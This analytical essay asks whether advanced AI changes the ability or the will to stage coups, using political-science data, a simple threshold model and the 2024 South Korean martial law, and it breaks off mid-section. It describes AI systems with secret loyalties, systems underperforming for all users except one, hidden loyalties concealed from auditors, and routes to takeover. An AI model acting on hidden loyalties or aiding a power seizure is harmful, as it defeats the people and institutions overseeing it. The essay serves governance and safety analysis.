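# Does advanced AI change the ability to stage a coup, the will to stage one, or both?

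## What a coup attempt needs: ability and disposition

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of a government by people who already belong to the state, usually its soldiers. Coups are the most common way for leaders to lose office outside the rules. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) identifies 489 irregular exits from power between 1875 and 2005, using a historical dataset of political leaders. Coups account for 70% of these exits and foreign intervention for 9%.

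Political scientists usually explain coups by whether a person or group is able to take power and whether they are disposed to try. Advanced AI could plausibly affect either. Machines that do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers might let a plotter succeed with far fewer willing people. AI might also make power more valuable to hold, or make a rival's victory look so dangerous that someone who would never have considered a coup begins to. One of these claims could be true and the other false, so it helps to define the terms first.

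### Coups, self-coups and AI-enabled coups

Most researchers use the definition in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which describes a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. "Illegal" excludes the Thai general who advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, since giving advice broke no law. "Within the state apparatus" excludes rebels, protesters and foreign armies, so the Tanzanian invasion that toppled Idi Amin in 1979 is not a coup. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 is one, because Iranians carried it out, even if the CIA helped. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments have every reason to invent. An attempt counts as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne admit that this threshold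 is somewhat arbitrary, but it does classify cases like the Soviet coup of 1991, which failed because its leaders removed Gorbachev for only three days.

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unchecked power. Powell and Thyne exclude these too, because nobody is unseating the executive. They removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate cases, but that number includes only those that earlier researchers had classified as coups.

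An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group in which advanced AI does work that used to need many people. The term comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very capable AI. The report is about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought considered the systems of early 2025 far less capable than this.

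This third term is broader than the standard definition, mainly because it covers more kinds of plotters. Forethought considers military officials, heads of state and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely plotters. Military officials fit the standard definition. A head of state who uses obedient machines to escape legal limits is staging a self-coup. But the chief executive of an AI company holds no state office, so if he took over a government with machines his company had built, Powell and Thyne's coding rules would exclude the event, as they exclude mercenary raids.

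The word "overt" is also hard to apply to some AI scenarios. Forethought worries about AI systems with a hidden allegiance, and about leaders who use AI to find legal weak points in a constitution. Ordinary conspirators also prepare in secret, and in most of these cases the final move would be visible. A takeover by a long series of lawful-looking steps is harder to classify, because there might never be a day on which someone coding coup data could say that the attempt took place.

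So the historical counts are directly relevant to the officer planning a coup, less directly relevant to the president, and barely relevant to the company executive.

### Where the split comes from

The division between ability and disposition goes back at least to the political scientist Samuel Finer, who examined why armies intervene in politics in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). For Finer, disposition combines motives and mood. The motives include an army's idea of the national interest, the interests of the class or region its officers come from, its corporate concern for pay and autonomy, and plain ambition. Officers can hold these motives for decades before a mood, often anger after some humiliation, moves them to act. Opportunity comes from outside circumstances. A war or a domestic crisis makes the government depend on its army, and contempt for the politicians makes the army popular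 by comparison. Both conditions held in Spain in 1923, when no cabinet could survive without the army's support and the public disliked its politicians so much that it cheered General Primo de Rivera when he pushed them aside.

Finer expects the military to intervene when it has both the disposition and the opportunity, and not to when it has neither. In Iraq in 1952, General Mahmud, the chief of the general staff, had ample opportunity but apparently lacked the disposition. The Regent handed him the government because the police could not contain the riots. Mahmud restored order and resigned two months later; Finer heard that he had no political ambitions. Disposition without opportunity produces failed risings, such as the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920 and the revolt of four French generals in Algeria in 1961. General Sanjurjo, who rose against the Spanish Republic in 1932, even knew that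 he would fail, but felt that honour obliged him to try.

Finer saw ability and disposition as connected. Civilian misrule could give an army both the opportunity and the motive for a coup, and he thought that realising nobody could stop them might itself put officers in the mood to act.

Later work made the account of ability more precise. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) compare Syria and France. No specialist believes the two countries are about equally safe from coups, but a count of recent coups would suggest they are, since Syria's last successful coup was in 1970 and France's was in 1958. Belkin and Schofer explain that France lacks the deep conditions for a coup, while Syria under Asad had them but the regime kept them in check by "coup-proofing": patronage, rival armed forces that watched each other, and officers picked by ethnic group.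 If the regime had stopped, conspiracies would probably have followed.

Belkin and Schofer therefore measure coup risk, meaning the probability that a coup is attempted, not that it succeeds, from slow-moving conditions: the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and the country's history of coups. They distinguish these conditions from triggers such as an economic crisis or an officer's grievance, much as a doctor distinguishes high cholesterol from the jog that brings on a heart attack. A trigger does not lead to a coup without the underlying conditions. They give little weight to disposition, at least as an explanation of why some countries have coups and others do not, because all armies have officers with grievances.

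Powell sorts the methods of coup-proofing by whether they reduce the army's ability to stage a coup or its willingness. A ruler can reduce the army's ability, for instance by disarming it or by setting up a parallel force. The early United States was an extreme case. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the government had cut the Continental Army to 700 men. It soon cut the army again, to 80 privates who guarded stores at Fort Pitt and West Point under officers no higher than captain. These men could not have overthrown Congress even if they had wanted to. A ruler can also reduce the army's willingness with what Powell calls spoils, such as higher pay and better equipment.

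In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, also from 2012, Powell argues that a richer army should be less willing to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if it does. Spoils would therefore reduce disposition while increasing ability, which is why the two need separate accounts. Powell tested the argument on a global sample from 1961 to 2000, using a statistical model that treats the decision to attempt a coup and its outcome as linked steps. He found that both kinds of coup-proofing deterred coups, and that features of the military mattered far more than economic conditions did.

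### How often coups happen and how often they work

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, checked the doubtful events against newspapers and other records, and identified 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded (227, against 230 that failed). The success rate does not vary much by region, except in Europe, where there are too few cases to draw a conclusion.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
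|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 49.7% |

Belkin and Schofer, drawing on earlier tallies, report a similar success rate: 51% of about 357 attempts in the developing world between 1945 and 1985. The rate varies over time. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, though attempts were by then much less frequent than in the mid-1960s, the peak in Powell and Thyne's data.

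A coup attempt is unusual in any one country in any one year. The world total is about seven and a half attempts a year. Powell and Thyne publish no rate per country, but a rough estimate is possible. If there were 150 states on average over those 61 years, there were about 9,150 country-years and one attempt for roughly every 20 of them, or 5%. The 150 is an assumption, and the real number rose steeply as colonies became independent. The rate also varied widely between countries, since all the attempts happened in 94 states. Some of those states had several attempts in the same year, so the share of country-years with any attempt is lower than 5%.

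In established democracies the rate is far lower still. Europe had 12 attempts in six decades, and some of its countries were dictatorships during that time. Belkin and Schofer describe coups in the industrialised West as very rare. Master's students at the London School of Economics tested statistical predictors of coups on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. They report in *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* that over 90% of coups have happened under non-democracies. That share would be high in any period when most governments were undemocratic, but it is consistent with a lower rate in democracies. Their models also missed both the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The students attribute this to their method, because a model based on factors such as military influence in government cannot detect a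 crisis that grows out of political rhetoric and eroding electoral norms.

The main theories of why established democracies are so safe from coups are mostly about ability, and they do not assume that nobody there wants to seize power. Finer thought that where the public is strongly attached to its civil institutions, an army finds few openings and gets little support if it acts anyway. Belkin and Schofer see very little possibility of a military takeover in a country like the United States, whatever its soldiers want and however alienated they are. Disposition may well be low in these countries too, but a long record without coups is weak evidence of that, because hardly anyone there has had a realistic chance to stage one.

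### When an actor tries

A simple rule makes the two halves precise. Consider one actor who is deciding whether to attempt a coup. Let $p$ be the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let $W$ be the value to the actor of winning, $F$ the value of trying and failing, and $S$ the value of not trying at all. An attempt is then a gamble that pays $W$ with probability $p$ and $F$ otherwise, and the actor takes it when it is worth more on average than staying put:

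$$pW + (1-p)F > S$$

As long as winning is better than failing, this rearranges to

$$p > \frac{S-F}{W-F}$$

The fraction on the right is the attempt threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the actor would try. Ability is $p$, and a lower threshold means a stronger disposition. The threshold falls if winning becomes more attractive, failing becomes less bad, or the alternative to a coup gets worse.

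As a purely illustrative example, suppose staying put is worth $S = 0$, winning is worth 10, and failing, which may mean prison or death, is worth −30. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75. At an even chance of success, the gamble is worth −10 and the actor doesn't try. At a chance of 0.8, it is worth 2 and the actor tries. Doubling all three values would not change the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, both measured against staying put. Here that ratio is 30 to 10, so the odds of success must be better than three to one.

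Finer's two odd generals fit the rule quite well. If Mahmud thought ruling Iraq was no better than handing it back, then his $W$ was no higher than his $S$ and his threshold was at least 1, so no opportunity could have persuaded him to try. Sanjurjo seems to have preferred an honourable defeat to doing nothing, which puts his $F$ above his $S$ and his threshold below zero, so he would try at any odds. Zhu (2024), in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, claims that coups are all-or-nothing gambles that no plotter would take without some assurance of success. Sanjurjo is a counterexample, but the claim is reasonable as a description of most plotters, and the rule depends on something like it.

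Numbers can also illustrate Powell's point about spoils. Suppose a pay rise makes army life more comfortable and lifts $S$ from 0 to 4, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85. If new equipment also raises the army's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8, the army still won't attempt a coup, because its chance is below the threshold. If the equipment instead raised the chance to 0.9, the ruler's spending would lead to a coup attempt. The net effect depends on the sizes of the two increases, and in Powell's data the deterrent effect was larger.

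The rule leaves out at least three things that matter. The first is that people act on what they believe their odds are, while ability as defined here is the real chance of success. The record suggests the gap can be wide. If every plotter had the base-case payoffs and judged the odds correctly, at least three attempts in four would succeed, but only about half do. Either real plotters have lower thresholds than the base case, because they want power more or fear failure less, or they overrate their chances. We can't tell which from the counts alone. So a technology could lead to more attempts just by making people overconfident, without making anyone more able to succeed.

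Some people would refuse at any odds because they think a coup is wrong. The formula can represent them by setting $W$ below $S$, as with Mahmud, but this hides how they differ from people who are indifferent to power. A larger prize might interest an indifferent general, but it will not move someone who refuses on principle and may not have weighed the odds and payoffs at all. Finer gives the example of Pakistan's commanders, who had adopted the British tradition that an army keeps out of politics and twice turned down a governor-general's invitation to set up a dictatorship. Such traditions can weaken over time, as they did in Pakistan, where General Ayub Khan took power in 1958.

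The rule's largest omission is that coups are group efforts. A leader needs collaborators, meaning anyone whose active help or inaction the plan depends on. Each has their own threshold and judges the odds partly by guessing what the others will do. Powell and Thyne recount that Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. He lacked the ability because soldiers who could have helped him were not disposed to do so. A leader's ability therefore consists largely of other people's dispositions. The rule can still be applied to the leader alone, with everyone else's reluctance counted as a lower $p$, as long as one remembers that $p$ includes their dispositions. This matters a good deal for AI, because replacing a soldier with a machine also removes the possibility that the soldier will refuse.

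In these terms, the question is whether advanced AI raises $p$, lowers the threshold $(S-F)/(W-F)$, or does both. An actor with the base-case payoffs and an even chance of success does not attempt a coup, because his threshold is 0.75. AI could lead him to attempt one by raising his chance above 0.75, without changing what he wants. It could instead change his payoffs until an even chance is good enough. Two smaller changes could also combine. Raising his chance to 0.65 would not be enough by itself, and neither would making failure half as bad for him, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. Together they would be enough, because 0.65 exceeds 0.6.

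Most existing arguments concern the first route. Forethought's report lists three risk factors, all of them ways to raise $p$: AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people's sole access to the strongest capabilities. Forethought also touches on motive when it suggests that some leaders might not consider seizing power until they see a clear opening.

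## How AI could reduce the number of people a coup needs

The case for AI raising $p$ starts from the number of people needed to seize power. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going. A plotter needs at least the soldiers and usually some officials, any of whom can disobey, stall, warn the other side or stay at home. In Forethought's view, human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

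AI systems that surpass human experts could do the work of a coup plotter's collaborators, including a soldier's physical work if robots become good enough, and developers could build those systems to obey one person. Fewer people could then let the plotter down, so the coup would be more likely to succeed.

Needing many people is a strong protection against a coup, even when each of them is quite willing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan needs ten commanders and each has a 0.9 probability of going along, whatever the others do. The probability that all ten go along is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If machines that never refuse take over the work of five of them, it rises to $0.9^5$, or 0.59. A plotter with the base-case payoffs, who wants a chance above 0.75, would still not try unless the plan needed no more than two commanders, since $0.9^2$ is 0.81 and $0.9^3$ is 0.73.

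AI could also replace civilian officials. Forethought notes that governments often hold legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law selectively against opponents and watch far more people. He could also replace employees who might obstruct him. An official at an electoral commission, for example, can delay carrying out a dubious instruction or tell a newspaper about it. If software that follows every instruction from the top did such jobs, a president could carry out much of a self-coup without using soldiers.

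History supports the claim that plotters need people and that people sometimes refuse. The claim that machines will be able to do the work is a forecast. The claim that they would not refuse is weaker than it looks, because it means only that someone *could* build them that way. Developers could also build machines that refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript does, in which case automation would lower $p$.

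So the argument shows that automation would make a plotter's ability depend on a design choice, but not that it would make coups easier. That ability consists largely of other people's willingness to go along. In a human army, upbringing, training, law and fear shape the disposition to refuse in thousands of people over years, and nobody knows quite how strong it is until someone attempts a coup. In an automated army, a few people would decide in advance whether every copy of a system would refuse.

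AI could also help a plotter judge his chances. A general who sounds out his colonels risks being reported by one of them. Forethought suggests that a head of state with good AI advisers could ask them whether the army's systems are loyal enough to support a coup. Plotters who knew their odds would make fewer hopeless attempts, and a larger share of their attempts would succeed.

### Why a minority can win

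During a coup, each officer watches the others, so ten independent commanders are a poor model of an army. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, is the best-known account of this and uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. As the historian Danny Orbach explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), writers before Singh tended to see a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a violent election, which the side with more support wins.

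Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so has to guess what that will be. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining the side that seemed more likely to win.

A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will win with probability $q$. Let $g$ be how much better it is for him to end up on the winning side than on the losing side, and let $d$ be the value he places on standing by the legal government whatever happens. Joining the coup is worth $qg$ to him and staying loyal is worth $(1-q)g + d$, so he joins when

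$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2g}$$

With $g = 10$ and $d = 2$, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding, even though he would rather it failed. If $d$ is as large as $g$, he won't join however likely he thinks success is. In these terms, Singh's finding that ideology hardly matters means that $d$ is usually small compared with the danger of backing the loser.

In an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, explains how a minority can prevail. Soldiers who dislike a government still enforce its orders because each expects the others to do so. A plotter with a tenth of the army can break that expectation by making his victory look settled. The rest may prefer the old government, but they don't know that most of their colleagues do too, and it is dangerous to ask.

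The stronger side can also lose because it believes its soldiers will disobey. In Singh's account of the Soviet coup of 1991, which Orbach summarises, the plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's people persuaded the army and the public that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on parliament.

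Formal models give similar results. In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, they may never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to join. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models a coup as coordination within an elite, where a participant's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. If that is right, a plotter with machines would need only a few, as long as they were in the right place.

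Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it goes too far. Seven of the eight coup attempts Singh studied closely happened in Ghana, and the data leave out everything before 1950. In July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this did not sound credible while Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels occupied a major television station and announced their success, but President Erdogan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

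These cases fit the idea that officers act on expectations. But they also show that shared convictions determine which claims of victory people believe, and that civilians can change a coup's chances of success when plotters cannot silence them.

AI systems might not choose sides by guessing who will win. An advanced system could perhaps predict the winner better than any colonel, but its designers decide whether the prediction affects what it does. Davidson gives the example of a force in which 10% of the systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing by default in any chaotic constitutional crisis. He thinks that would be enough for a successful coup.

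In a human army, the 90% stand aside because they believe the coup has won, and the plotter has to maintain that belief. In Davidson's example, the systems stand aside because someone decided years earlier that they should do nothing when in doubt. That rule helps whoever moves first, even though it sounds cautious. If the 90% defended the constitutional order instead, the plotter would be heavily outgunned and could not win by broadcasting that the coup had succeeded. But the systems would then have to judge which side was lawful, and Forethought warns that this is very hard to specify for a crisis in which the authorities themselves disagree.

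AI could also strengthen Singh's mechanism while people still hold the key posts. In a scenario from Forethought that requires no robot soldiers, nearly all of an army's officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few plotters gain control of the system and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support. The officers then go along with the coup because they expect it to succeed.

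### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's three risk factors help a plotter in different ways. With singular loyalty, a system's developers or owners openly build it to put one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. With secret loyalty, a system appears to serve the army or the government but will act for someone else when told to. With exclusive access, only a few people can use the strongest AI, for instance for strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyber offence.

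Both kinds of loyalty remove the need for collaborators inside the state. Exclusive access mainly removes the need to recruit experts, such as planners, lawyers and engineers. It also weakens the resistance, which has worse tools. Forethought thinks that a takeover would be hard if powerful capabilities were widely shared, because different groups could keep each other in check.

Heads of state benefit most from singular loyalty because they can ask for it openly. A president can say that a commander-in-chief's machines should follow the commander-in-chief, and Davidson told AXRP that he can't be confident current US law would forbid this. He argues that the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but was not written with robot armies in mind. Existing practice also helps the president, because today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and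 human operators are responsible for keeping within the law.

Opponents with good AI could not easily undo this, because the government would own the machines and decide what software runs on them. Davidson therefore thinks singular loyalty alone could be enough for a president's coup. He is less sure that exclusive access alone could be enough, and expects a president would mostly use it for advice on bringing loyal systems into the army and the civil service.

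A company's chief executive has early access to the strongest AI systems by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. But the chief executive has no lawful claim to an army's obedience, so he would need to build secret loyalties into the systems. Those could be exposed, a risk the president avoids by acting openly. Davidson points out that a company might install a hidden loyalty successfully and still be exposed five years later, when someone tests a stored copy of the system with a better method.

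Military officers fall in between. They could benefit from a command structure that gives one commander's orders too much weight, or from being among the few people cleared to use the most powerful cyber tools.

The factors also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal to him could order it to build a secret loyalty into later systems, with no human engineers to object. Someone with exclusive access could use it to hide such loyalties from auditors with weaker AI. Systems with a secret loyalty could also create exclusive access, by helping one person fully while underperforming for everyone else. Someone with one of these advantages could therefore gain the other two, and a company head might end up with influence over an army without the army knowing.

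Forethought illustrates these routes with invented scenarios, which show that the steps fit together but not how likely they are. There is little historical evidence about the company route. Asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to stage a coup, Davidson said he knew of no case. He explained that the weapons needed soldiers, who were committed to the law, and that armies bought from several suppliers, who would all have had to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, but the second would disappear only if one or very few AI developers supplied everything.

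### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's brief martial law shows how human reluctance can hinder a coup, though no coup so far has involved an automated army. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. The constitution allows the Assembly to demand an end to martial law, so the plan depended on preventing a vote, and it failed within about six hours.

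Yoon had chosen his collaborators in advance, putting former pupils of his old high school into key posts in the army, the police and the intelligence service, according to Ro, Croissant and Kuehn, writing for the German research institute GIGA (2025). The defence minister and the commanders of several elite units met in secret during 2024, sometimes with Yoon present.

Immediately before announcing martial law, Yoon told the prime minister and nine other cabinet members of his plan, according to the Constitutional Court's ruling in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The prime minister and the relevant ministers did not sign the declaration. The law required their signatures, but the operation went ahead anyway because it did not need their work.

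The police did cooperate. After six calls from Yoon, the national commissioner ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, and some members had to climb fences to get in. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows and entered the main building. The court found that Yoon told the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside", but they didn't do it. According to GIGA, citizens physically confronted the soldiers and kept them out of the main hall, where 190 lawmakers, some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Elsewhere, the troops met less resistance and secured the offices of the National Election Commission.

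Observers disagree about what decided the outcome. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, an article from the same month, concludes that the military's self-restraint was seemingly the only thing that stopped Yoon. Ro and his colleagues give more credit to the opposition and civil society. They report that some soldiers refused orders or stalled but that significant parts of the deployed units complied, and they think a less amateurish attempt might have worked. The Lowy Institute's *South Korea's president must resign* also focuses mainly on incompetence and describes the coordination between army and police as poor.

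These explanations mostly fit together. Unarmed citizens can block special forces only if the soldiers are unwilling to hurt them. Bad timing let the lawmakers into the building, but soldiers inside still had an order to drag them out. So the soldiers' reluctance to use violence was almost certainly necessary for the result, but it was not enough by itself, because the lawmakers also had to show up and vote.

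The soldiers' motives are harder to establish. Some may have rejected the order on principle. The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup* mentions two other influences, the imprisonment of an earlier coup's leaders and how terrible using force on citizens would have looked on live television. A soldier who holds back because he fears prison is making the kind of calculation Singh describes. That fear proved justified in February 2026, when a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. KBS World's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* lists 30 years for the defence minister and 12 for the national police commissioner. Kim (2026) reported in July, in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, that Yoon has appealed.

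At the decisive moment, machines that put the president's orders above the law would not have stalled at the door, because neither the crowd nor the prospect of a trial would have deterred them. Yoon might also have been able to ignore the vote, which had force largely because soldiers and officials were likely to respect it.

Automation would also have removed an early warning, because a president who doesn't need loyal commanders doesn't have to appoint them. From July 2024, opposition lawmakers challenged Yoon's choices for defence minister and senior commands, and asked whether he was preparing for martial law.

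But obedient machines would not have fixed the poor planning. If Yoon had sent them as late as he sent the soldiers, lawmakers would already have been in the building when they arrived. The machines also would not have supplied the missing signatures or made the decree popular. A force built to obey the law might even have stopped him sooner, if it could recognise that the order was illegal. That would have been difficult, because the constitution lets the president declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule that Yoon had abused this power.

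The scholars who built the Colpus dataset of coups report in Asia Times that around 80% of self-coups succeed. Where presidents already succeed that often, automation can raise $p$ by at most about 0.2. It could raise $p$ much more in established democracies, where few leaders attempt a self-coup and reluctant soldiers and officials keep the chance of success low. The argument that AI increases the ability to stage a coup is therefore strongest for the countries with the least history of coups.

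### Governing after the coup

A group that can seize a capital may still be unable to run the country. In January 2025, hundreds of presidential guards at Yoon's residence blocked the first attempt to arrest him, but they could not restore him to power. Critics of the ability argument can fairly object that a ruler needs people to accept his authority and turn up for work, and that armed machines don't provide either.

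Davidson gives the example of soldiers in Ghana who took power and later handed it back because dissatisfaction was so widespread that they could not govern well. Even a successful coup can do considerable economic damage. In *Political Fragility*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Tucker and Aya (2026) estimate that coups can reduce GDP growth by around 2.3 percentage points in the same year and around five points in total over the next five years.

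He replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. The Ghanaian officers gave way because the country could not function without the rest of society. A ruler with automated offices, factories and power stations could manage without the strikers. Forethought adds that the ruler could later replace his own supporters too, which would change what power is worth to him.

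Replacing workers with AI would reduce the threat of a strike more than it would reduce the other economic costs of a coup. Tucker and Aya find that coups reduce growth mainly by lowering private consumption and investment, and that foreign sanctions are often an important cause. Replacing workers would not make frightened households spend or other countries trade. A ruler with a fully automated economy might not care much about households, but he might still need foreign parts and materials.

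Davidson expects that even a president with a robot army would use no more force than necessary, because it would help him if people still saw his leadership as legitimate.

The reply also assumes far more automation than the coup needs. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough to take power when they could keep other forces from intervening. Replacing everyone who might strike would mean automating most of an economy. If armies automate first, there could be years in which a plotter can seize the government with machines but still needs millions of people to go to work. The objection would hold in that period, but it would bear more on disposition than on ability, because under Powell and Thyne's rule a coup still counts as successful if the junta collapses after a month. A plotter who expects that outcome has less to gain, so he will want better odds before he tries.

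## Who gains the means, and what stands in their way

Software that reads every officer's messages would make it harder for officers to plot against their president. It would also help the president find and dismiss officers who would refuse to close parliament for him. The officers' chance of success, $p$, would fall and his would rise, because an actor's $p$ depends on the means of those who resist him as well as on his own.

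So AI might protect rulers from their armies and also make self-coups easier. If it does, the standard data could mislead people, because Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups. Their counts would fall if officers stopped attempting coups, even if presidents began attempting self-coups.

### Rulers and their armies

Rulers often protect themselves by making their armies worse at fighting. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire at first tried to strengthen his, according to Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014). He raised military spending and sent hundreds of officers to good Western schools. Then his high command objected to his choice of prime minister. Mobutu backed down, and afterwards he divided his forces by creating many special units and security services, often with the same duties. One list has nine. A plotter would have had to win over several of these forces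 or fight them, and soldiers dislike fighting each other. In a dataset Powell cites, more than half of successful coups were bloodless.

Dividing the armed forces to guard against coups makes them fight badly. Zaire's air force accidentally bombed its own ground troops just before the first Shaba war, and Muammar Qaddafi kept moving his commanders around without warning while Libya was at war with Chad.

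Powell tested some consequences of this with global data from 1962 to 2000. Leaders at high risk of a coup were more likely to start international disputes, apparently as a distraction, but this tendency was weaker where they had strong structural coup-proofing, such as rival forces. Such measures may have made rulers feel safer, or they may have left armies unfit to start disputes, and Powell's theory allows for both. His earlier finding that coup-proofing deterred coup attempts is more direct evidence that it works.

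AI could let a ruler have an army that fights well without raising the risk of a coup. Human officers who have learned to fight together can also plot together. Machines could share information and move as one force, but only on the ruler's order.

Rulers face a similar choice when they appoint subordinates. A capable general wins wars but is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre ones. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) argues that AI gives dictators two ways to avoid this choice. They can use it to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them.

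His main example of surveillance is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials had enough influence to fight it, and their pressure led local governments to start scaling the system back in 2019. Generals would presumably have more influence than county officials.

Plotters are also much rarer than corrupt officials, which makes them harder to find. If ten of an army's 10,000 officers were plotting, software that flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else would flag nine plotters and about 100 loyal officers. Only about one suspect in twelve would be guilty. A ruler might still think it worthwhile to dismiss all 109, since that would remove nearly the whole conspiracy, but it would also give about 100 loyal officers a grievance.

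Replacing people avoids this problem. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who was pleased that some of her network's presenters don't exist and so can't be arrested. They also can't run onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital development minister has claimed that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will run half of federal government operations within two years. Neither the claim nor the plan is evidence that AI can do the work.

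A ruler who succeeded would still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to run the systems. He would depend on far fewer people, but each could do him more harm. His position would be better than Mobutu's if the engineers were easy to watch and to pay well, but it could be worse if they learned how much he needed them.

Established democracies have been very resistant to military coups but less resistant to self-coups, in which leaders dismantle the checks on their power one at a time. On AXRP, Davidson gave the examples of Hungary and Venezuela, and he described Venezuela as a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its presidents dismantled it. Such leaders currently have to hold a coalition together, so they need an ideology and a plausible excuse for each step. Davidson thinks AI would free them from much of this, and that rulers who are already fairly autocratic, as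 in China and Russia, could go furthest because they have already taken at least half of the steps.

The evidence makes it likely that AI favours rulers over their officers, but it is limited to old coup-proofing methods, one monitoring system that its targets weakened, and a forecast about replacing people. The conclusion also depends on the ruler controlling the machines.

### Officers and the chain of command

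An order such as "take that island" passes down through many levels of command, and people at each level turn it into smaller orders. Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that each of these people also has a little room to question the order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful.

Torges thinks automation is removing people's room to refuse orders, starting at the lowest levels of command. The US Air Force is developing "loyal wingmen", drones that replace human pilots who could have refused. One crewed aircraft directs several of them. The next step is a lead drone that takes a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm by itself. Armies could then automate higher levels of command until one human commanded a fully automated force. The danger starts well before that,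 because it grows as fewer people control a decisive share of the force.

Automation would take the ability to stage a coup away from most officers and concentrate it in a few posts. A colonel whose regiment consists of machines controlled only from the capital has no force to rebel with. If he controls the machines himself, he is far more dangerous than a colonel with a thousand soldiers, because he doesn't have to persuade anyone to follow him.

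Some of those posts may be obscure. Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested an admiral might turn his robot soldiers against the president. Davidson thought the people who buy and set up the software would be better placed to do this than the commanders who direct operations. Governments that look for disloyalty among generals might miss a plotter in procurement.

Torges models safeguards on those for nuclear weapons, which also put overwhelming force in a few hands. Some, such as cryptographic checks, ensure that a force acts only on genuine orders. Others limit how much of the force any one post can control and prevent all the systems from sharing a weakness. A third group checks the orders themselves, and might require two people to commit the force or have the machines refuse orders that fail a narrow test of legality.

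Commanders have good reason to accept the first two groups, which protect their control from hackers and disloyal subordinates, but they tend to resist checks on their own orders. If governments follow these incentives, they will make an automated army hard for an officer to steal well before they make it hard for a president to misuse. This argument rests on incentives, and no state has yet had to make the choice for a fully automated army. Nuclear states developed checks on orders from the top, so rulers can sometimes be brought to accept them.

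### Company leaders and other people's armies

The head of an AI company has the best tools but, unlike a president, does not command an army. The nearest precedents are the coups that rich American companies arranged through local soldiers in poor countries, most famously on behalf of a fruit company.

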